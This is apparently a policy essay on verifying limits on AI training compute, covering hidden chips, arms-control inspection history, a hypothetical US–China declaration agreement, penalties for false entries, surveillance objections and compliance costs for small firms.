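This supports Lifland's preference for limiting research compute as well as training runs. If companies only delay training, he adds, China could steal the improvements they accumulate in the meantime, or the ideas could spread in other ways. But limiting research compute at known companies would not stop others from using methods already published. The premise seems sound for pacing the leading developers over the next year or two, provided that regulators revise the thresholds often. It is much weaker as a basis for permanently banning a particular capability.

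### How much hidden compute would matter

No record will be complete, because a company could hide work in a known data centre or use one that nobody has found. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so using all of them would still leave smaller projects unchecked.

How much a gap matters depends on who relies on the record. Even the 6% error expected from audited accounts would be too much for a regulator enforcing a ceiling on training runs.

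A rival that has agreed to a pause, by contrast, wants to know how far ahead a cheater could get. Suppose two companies each normally use 300,000 chips for capabilities research, and one secretly keeps using 30,000 of them during a 12-week pause. If progress is proportional to compute, the cheater continues at a tenth of its usual pace and gains just over a week's progress. Research probably has diminishing returns, so a tenth of the chips may produce more than a tenth of the progress. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of compute, the cheater gains nearly four weeks. Even that might annoy the other company but probably would not persuade it to abandon the pause.

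The same gap could be much more serious between states, because the sides would have more time to exploit it. Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than the share. A government might stockpile chips because it expected a ban, or leave those in its military data centres unregistered. Even a government that had done neither would have to convince its rivals of that, which could require giving them access to military sites. If algorithms improved tenfold in a year, 10,000 hidden chips could do what had taken 100,000 the year before, so a gap that both sides could accept in 2027 might be unacceptable in 2028.

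Most of the world's AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres. This makes a national register of the largest companies plausible, and is a good reason to start it before the chips spread further.

### What inspectors learn

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in arms control. Rivals would often both be better off if they agreed to stop buying weapons, but they rarely reach such agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but whatever else they see could help their own side win a war.

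In their model, one state could arm secretly while another watches it. The first state will keep to an agreement only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the condition is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt, *S* is what the two states together save through the agreement, *G* is the cheater's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. With *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, monitoring has to detect at least 44% of attempts. If *G* rises to 100, it has to detect 89%.

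*τ* also has an upper limit. If the inspected state cannot safely allow enough access to detect more than 70% of attempts, an agreement is possible in the first example but not in the second. So monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, but a weapon that would give the cheater a decisive advantage requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes it harder to control. Some people expect the most advanced AI to be such a weapon.

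Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and journalists could see a battleship during the years it took to build. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain's navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The palaces and security offices that inspectors wanted to visit also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

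Large data centres are easy to see, but the work inside them is hard to classify. The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s suggests a solution. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides agreed on narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A device that releases only fingerprints of a cluster's traffic would serve a similar purpose, if engineers can build one that both sides trust.

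### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew the offer the following year, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

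They came closer after the Cuban missile crisis, partly through a misunderstanding. In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting what he believed was an American offer of two to four inspections. American negotiator Arthur Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Dean had spoken informally and without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and the two governments never agreed on what he had said.

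By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections. On 1 April, the United States and Britain formally proposed that number, along with seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The Soviet Union would accept no more than three of each. That July, Khrushchev told the negotiators that he would now permit no inspections. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests to continue.

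Mark Daley, writing about AI verification for War on the Rocks in August 2026, says that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of which was a bomb test. Inspectors choosing at random would have had a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If better instruments had reduced the ambiguous tremors to ten, the chance with three visits would have been 30%.

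Better screening would therefore have been worth more than the four visits the governments were arguing about. A chip register and power readings could provide some of this screening for AI, leaving inspectors fewer data centres to visit.

### A US–China duty to declare large runs

Daley applies these lessons to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have to declare in advance any training run on covered chips above a set amount of compute, and could not conduct such runs unmonitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could request controlled access to a site if something looked wrong.

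The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was training, but it would not limit how capable a model could be. The warning might be useful to both countries if neither expected a small lead to last, but a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give it. Daley assumes, but does not claim, that both countries want such an agreement.

Even aggregate records could reveal a lot. Suppose the secretariat tells each side every two weeks only the share of the other's registered compute that is working on declared runs. For one laboratory's 500,000 chips, the figure is 5% until the end of March, 60% until the end of June and 5% after that. The rival can infer that 300,000 chips spent about three months on a large run, or roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and can guess when the next model will be ready. Daley mentions other clues, such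 as hiring, scientific papers and satellite images, and warns that future AI systems may extract more from the stored records than anyone can today.

The secretariat could report once a quarter instead, which would reveal the schedule less precisely. But in the earlier illustration of a 12-week pause, a company gained by cheating if it went undetected for more than eight weeks. A quarterly report would protect the laboratory's secrets partly by making violations slower to detect.

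Daley proposes "filterability", in which the monitoring equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side could check exactly what information had left the building. He says it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. The two governments are far from testing it. The "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September include no verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

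Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle to domestic registration than to verification between rival states. A company that files its schedule with its own government risks a leak to competitors, but it can sue if that happens, and the agency does not normally want to destroy the company. National regulators can also accept the risk of receiving more information than they need. No one has yet shown that rival states can check each other without exposing secrets.

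### Finding false entries in time

The main difficulty with a national register is getting the first sign that an entry is false. After that, a court can order the company to hand over its logs and can question engineers under oath, and a refusal would itself be incriminating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If 50 employees know about a hidden run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that somebody will, but only about a 22% chance over a 90-day run.

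The penalty also has to be large enough to deter companies from hiding runs. If hiding a run is worth $500 million to a company and the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed it only for companies with turnover above $83 billion. Personal penalties for executives who sign false statements might be more effective, since the executives would get only part of the benefit of the hidden run.

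Training an AI model also takes much less time than building a warship. A navy that discovered an illegal battleship had years to respond, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP can be over in a month. Barnett warns that other countries might then never be sure that every copy of the model had been deleted, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips may run on just a few. Punishing the company would still help deter others, but to prevent the model from being created, a regulator needs to know about the run before it starts and check it while it is under way.

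States usually have to enforce agreements themselves. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the punishment for cheating is the end of the agreement, followed by an arms race or a war. The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if the honest side can still catch up. Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what will follow. This would at least reduce arguments after a suspicious finding.

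Catching every conceivable violation is too high a standard for such an agreement. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue against planning for the worst case. That seems sensible for declared data centres, where several partial checks can reinforce one another. The argument is harder to apply if one undetected training run could give a country a permanent advantage, since the agreement would exist mainly to prevent that worst case.

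### Preparing or acting now

Companies already publish some of this information voluntarily, but they tend to disclose what helps them. Coe and Vaynman similarly assume in their model that a state will reveal any information that benefits it, whether or not there is an agreement. A developer that spends a large share of its compute on safety has a reason to publish the figure, but one that spends 1% has no reason to unless investors or customers treat silence as a bad sign.

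Fist and colleagues, of the Institute for Progress, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would exceed its costs, partly because governments might regulate badly. They want preparation that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research turned out to be less dangerous than some people fear. They also worry that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Their recommendations have to meet five criteria:

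- they apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- they do not slow the spread of existing AI, or do so as little as possible
- they cost little, or bring clear benefits even if the risks prove small
- they do not put more cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage
- they do not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

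They would keep disclosures about the science of AI and the automation of research voluntary, and hope that employees and industry bodies will persuade companies to make them. They also recommend developing verification technology faster, so that an agreement is possible if governments later want one.

Lifland thinks companies should start pacing as soon as possible, with audited compute accounts as the first step. He would prefer government support but does not require it, so companies could begin without a law. He also argues that the accounts are necessary for "conditional" pacing, in which a company has to slow down only if it lacks certain safeguards or its models pass a danger threshold. Somebody would then have to verify that it had stopped, and it would be too late to start designing the accounts. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for clearer evidence of danger.

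The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because a basic register meets most of the Institute for Progress's criteria. It would cost little, apply mainly to a few large developers, and not slow the use of existing models. The criterion about cautious laboratories supports a legal duty. If only the more open companies publish how they use their compute, their competitors learn from them without disclosing anything themselves. A duty on all companies removes that disadvantage, at least within one country.

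People who reject pacing altogether can also accept a register, because those who want to stay ahead of a rival still have reasons to want to know how fast it is progressing. Hadfield and her co-authors proposed a register that set no safety standard, and Daley's agreement would let both countries continue development. The Trump administration wants both to win and to have more transparency. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the United States and China.

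Delay is also risky. Barnett considers it difficult to track down chips once they have spread, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model. A government can repeal a registration rule later, but if it waits to introduce one, it may not be able to find the chips. This is a strong argument for registering hardware and large runs immediately. It is less persuasive for compulsory technical attestation, because most of the necessary devices are still prototypes and a law might lock in a bad design. Panda's advice to prepare the technical work before a political opportunity arises suits attestation well.

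### Surveillance and controlled medicines

Many critics of Plan A's chip rules called them Orwellian or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that they resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and protect their stock. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules have not turned the country into a police state. He expects the chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent and to make the AI chip business more annoying than about 95% of American industries.

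Alexander, a psychiatrist, acknowledges that the medicine rules cause problems. Doctors fill in extra forms and argue with pharmacists, and patients miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages. Chip rules could similarly burden a university that has to wait for permission to resell its old chips. He also accepts that enforcing a rule can do more damage than the rule itself, as when America's ban on cocaine led to drug raids and street searches. But he thinks chip factories are easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

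The comparison works well for a list of serial numbers and owners, but less well for monitoring what the chips do. A data centre handles millions of people's private conversations, and an auditor's sample of workloads could include some of them, whereas a pharmacy's records contain nothing comparable. Plan A would also eventually let either the American or the Chinese government stop the chips, a power that officials don't have over medicine a patient has already bought. A government could misuse that power against a company it disliked, or against a whole country in a crisis.

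After 2030, Plan A would also stop big companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Alexander acknowledges that this is a real loss of freedom, but suggests it may be small, since few companies are likely to give away a model that cost $10 billion to train. In that case the ban would also achieve little, and the loss would be larger than he hopes if many companies would otherwise have released their models.

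The surveillance objection would grow stronger as algorithms improved, because the threshold would fall and the register would have to include smaller and smaller clusters, eventually even machines that belonged to universities and ordinary businesses. Barnett believes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require limits on research. He suggests that one way to enforce those limits would be to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which critics could reasonably call surveillance.

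*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that verification could centralise information and power. It recommends monitoring only large-scale compute, using methods that keep data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. Legislators could go further by keeping remote shutdown out of the law that creates the register, so that adding it later would take another vote. They could also write a minimum cluster size into the statute, although regulators would then be slower to respond to better algorithms.

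### Small firms, incumbents and moving abroad

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and a company that can afford one can also afford the paperwork. The US Commerce Department's estimate for its proposed reporting rule works out to about 330 hours a year for each company. If staff time costs $200 an hour, that is $67,000, or less than 0.1% of the cost of one run.

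Compliance would take up a larger share of a run's cost if regulators cut the threshold tenfold each year to keep up with better algorithms. After two years, the rule would cover runs that cost $1.4 million. The same paperwork would then be nearly 5% of the cost, and a compulsory $1 million audit would be about 70%. Lawmakers could limit this burden by asking small developers for a one-page notice and reserving audits for the largest. The regulator could still use the notices to see which small companies were getting close to the frontier.

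Incumbents could also benefit by shaping the definitions that registration depends on. Large companies usually supply much of the expertise when a regulator decides what counts as a training run or as capabilities research, and they may favor definitions that suit their own systems. However, evidence from Mertens and colleagues suggests that the main barrier to competing at the frontier is already the cost of compute, and a filing duty adds very little to that cost. Plan A's ban on open-weight models would protect incumbents much more, since it would remove competitors that give their models away, so the ban and registration need separate justifications.

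Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. A company can reincorporate abroad fairly easily, but replacing a cluster of 100,000 chips, its power supply and its researchers would be much harder. A register can also apply to any developer that sells access to its models in the country, as the EU's rules do. It would still miss a company that trains abroad and uses its model only internally.

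For that company, the home government would need help from the country where the chips are. Barnett expects that diplomatic and economic pressure could deal with a few uncooperative states, but that enough untracked chips there would make the whole system unworkable. If the chips had been registered before export, the two governments would at least know how many to look for.
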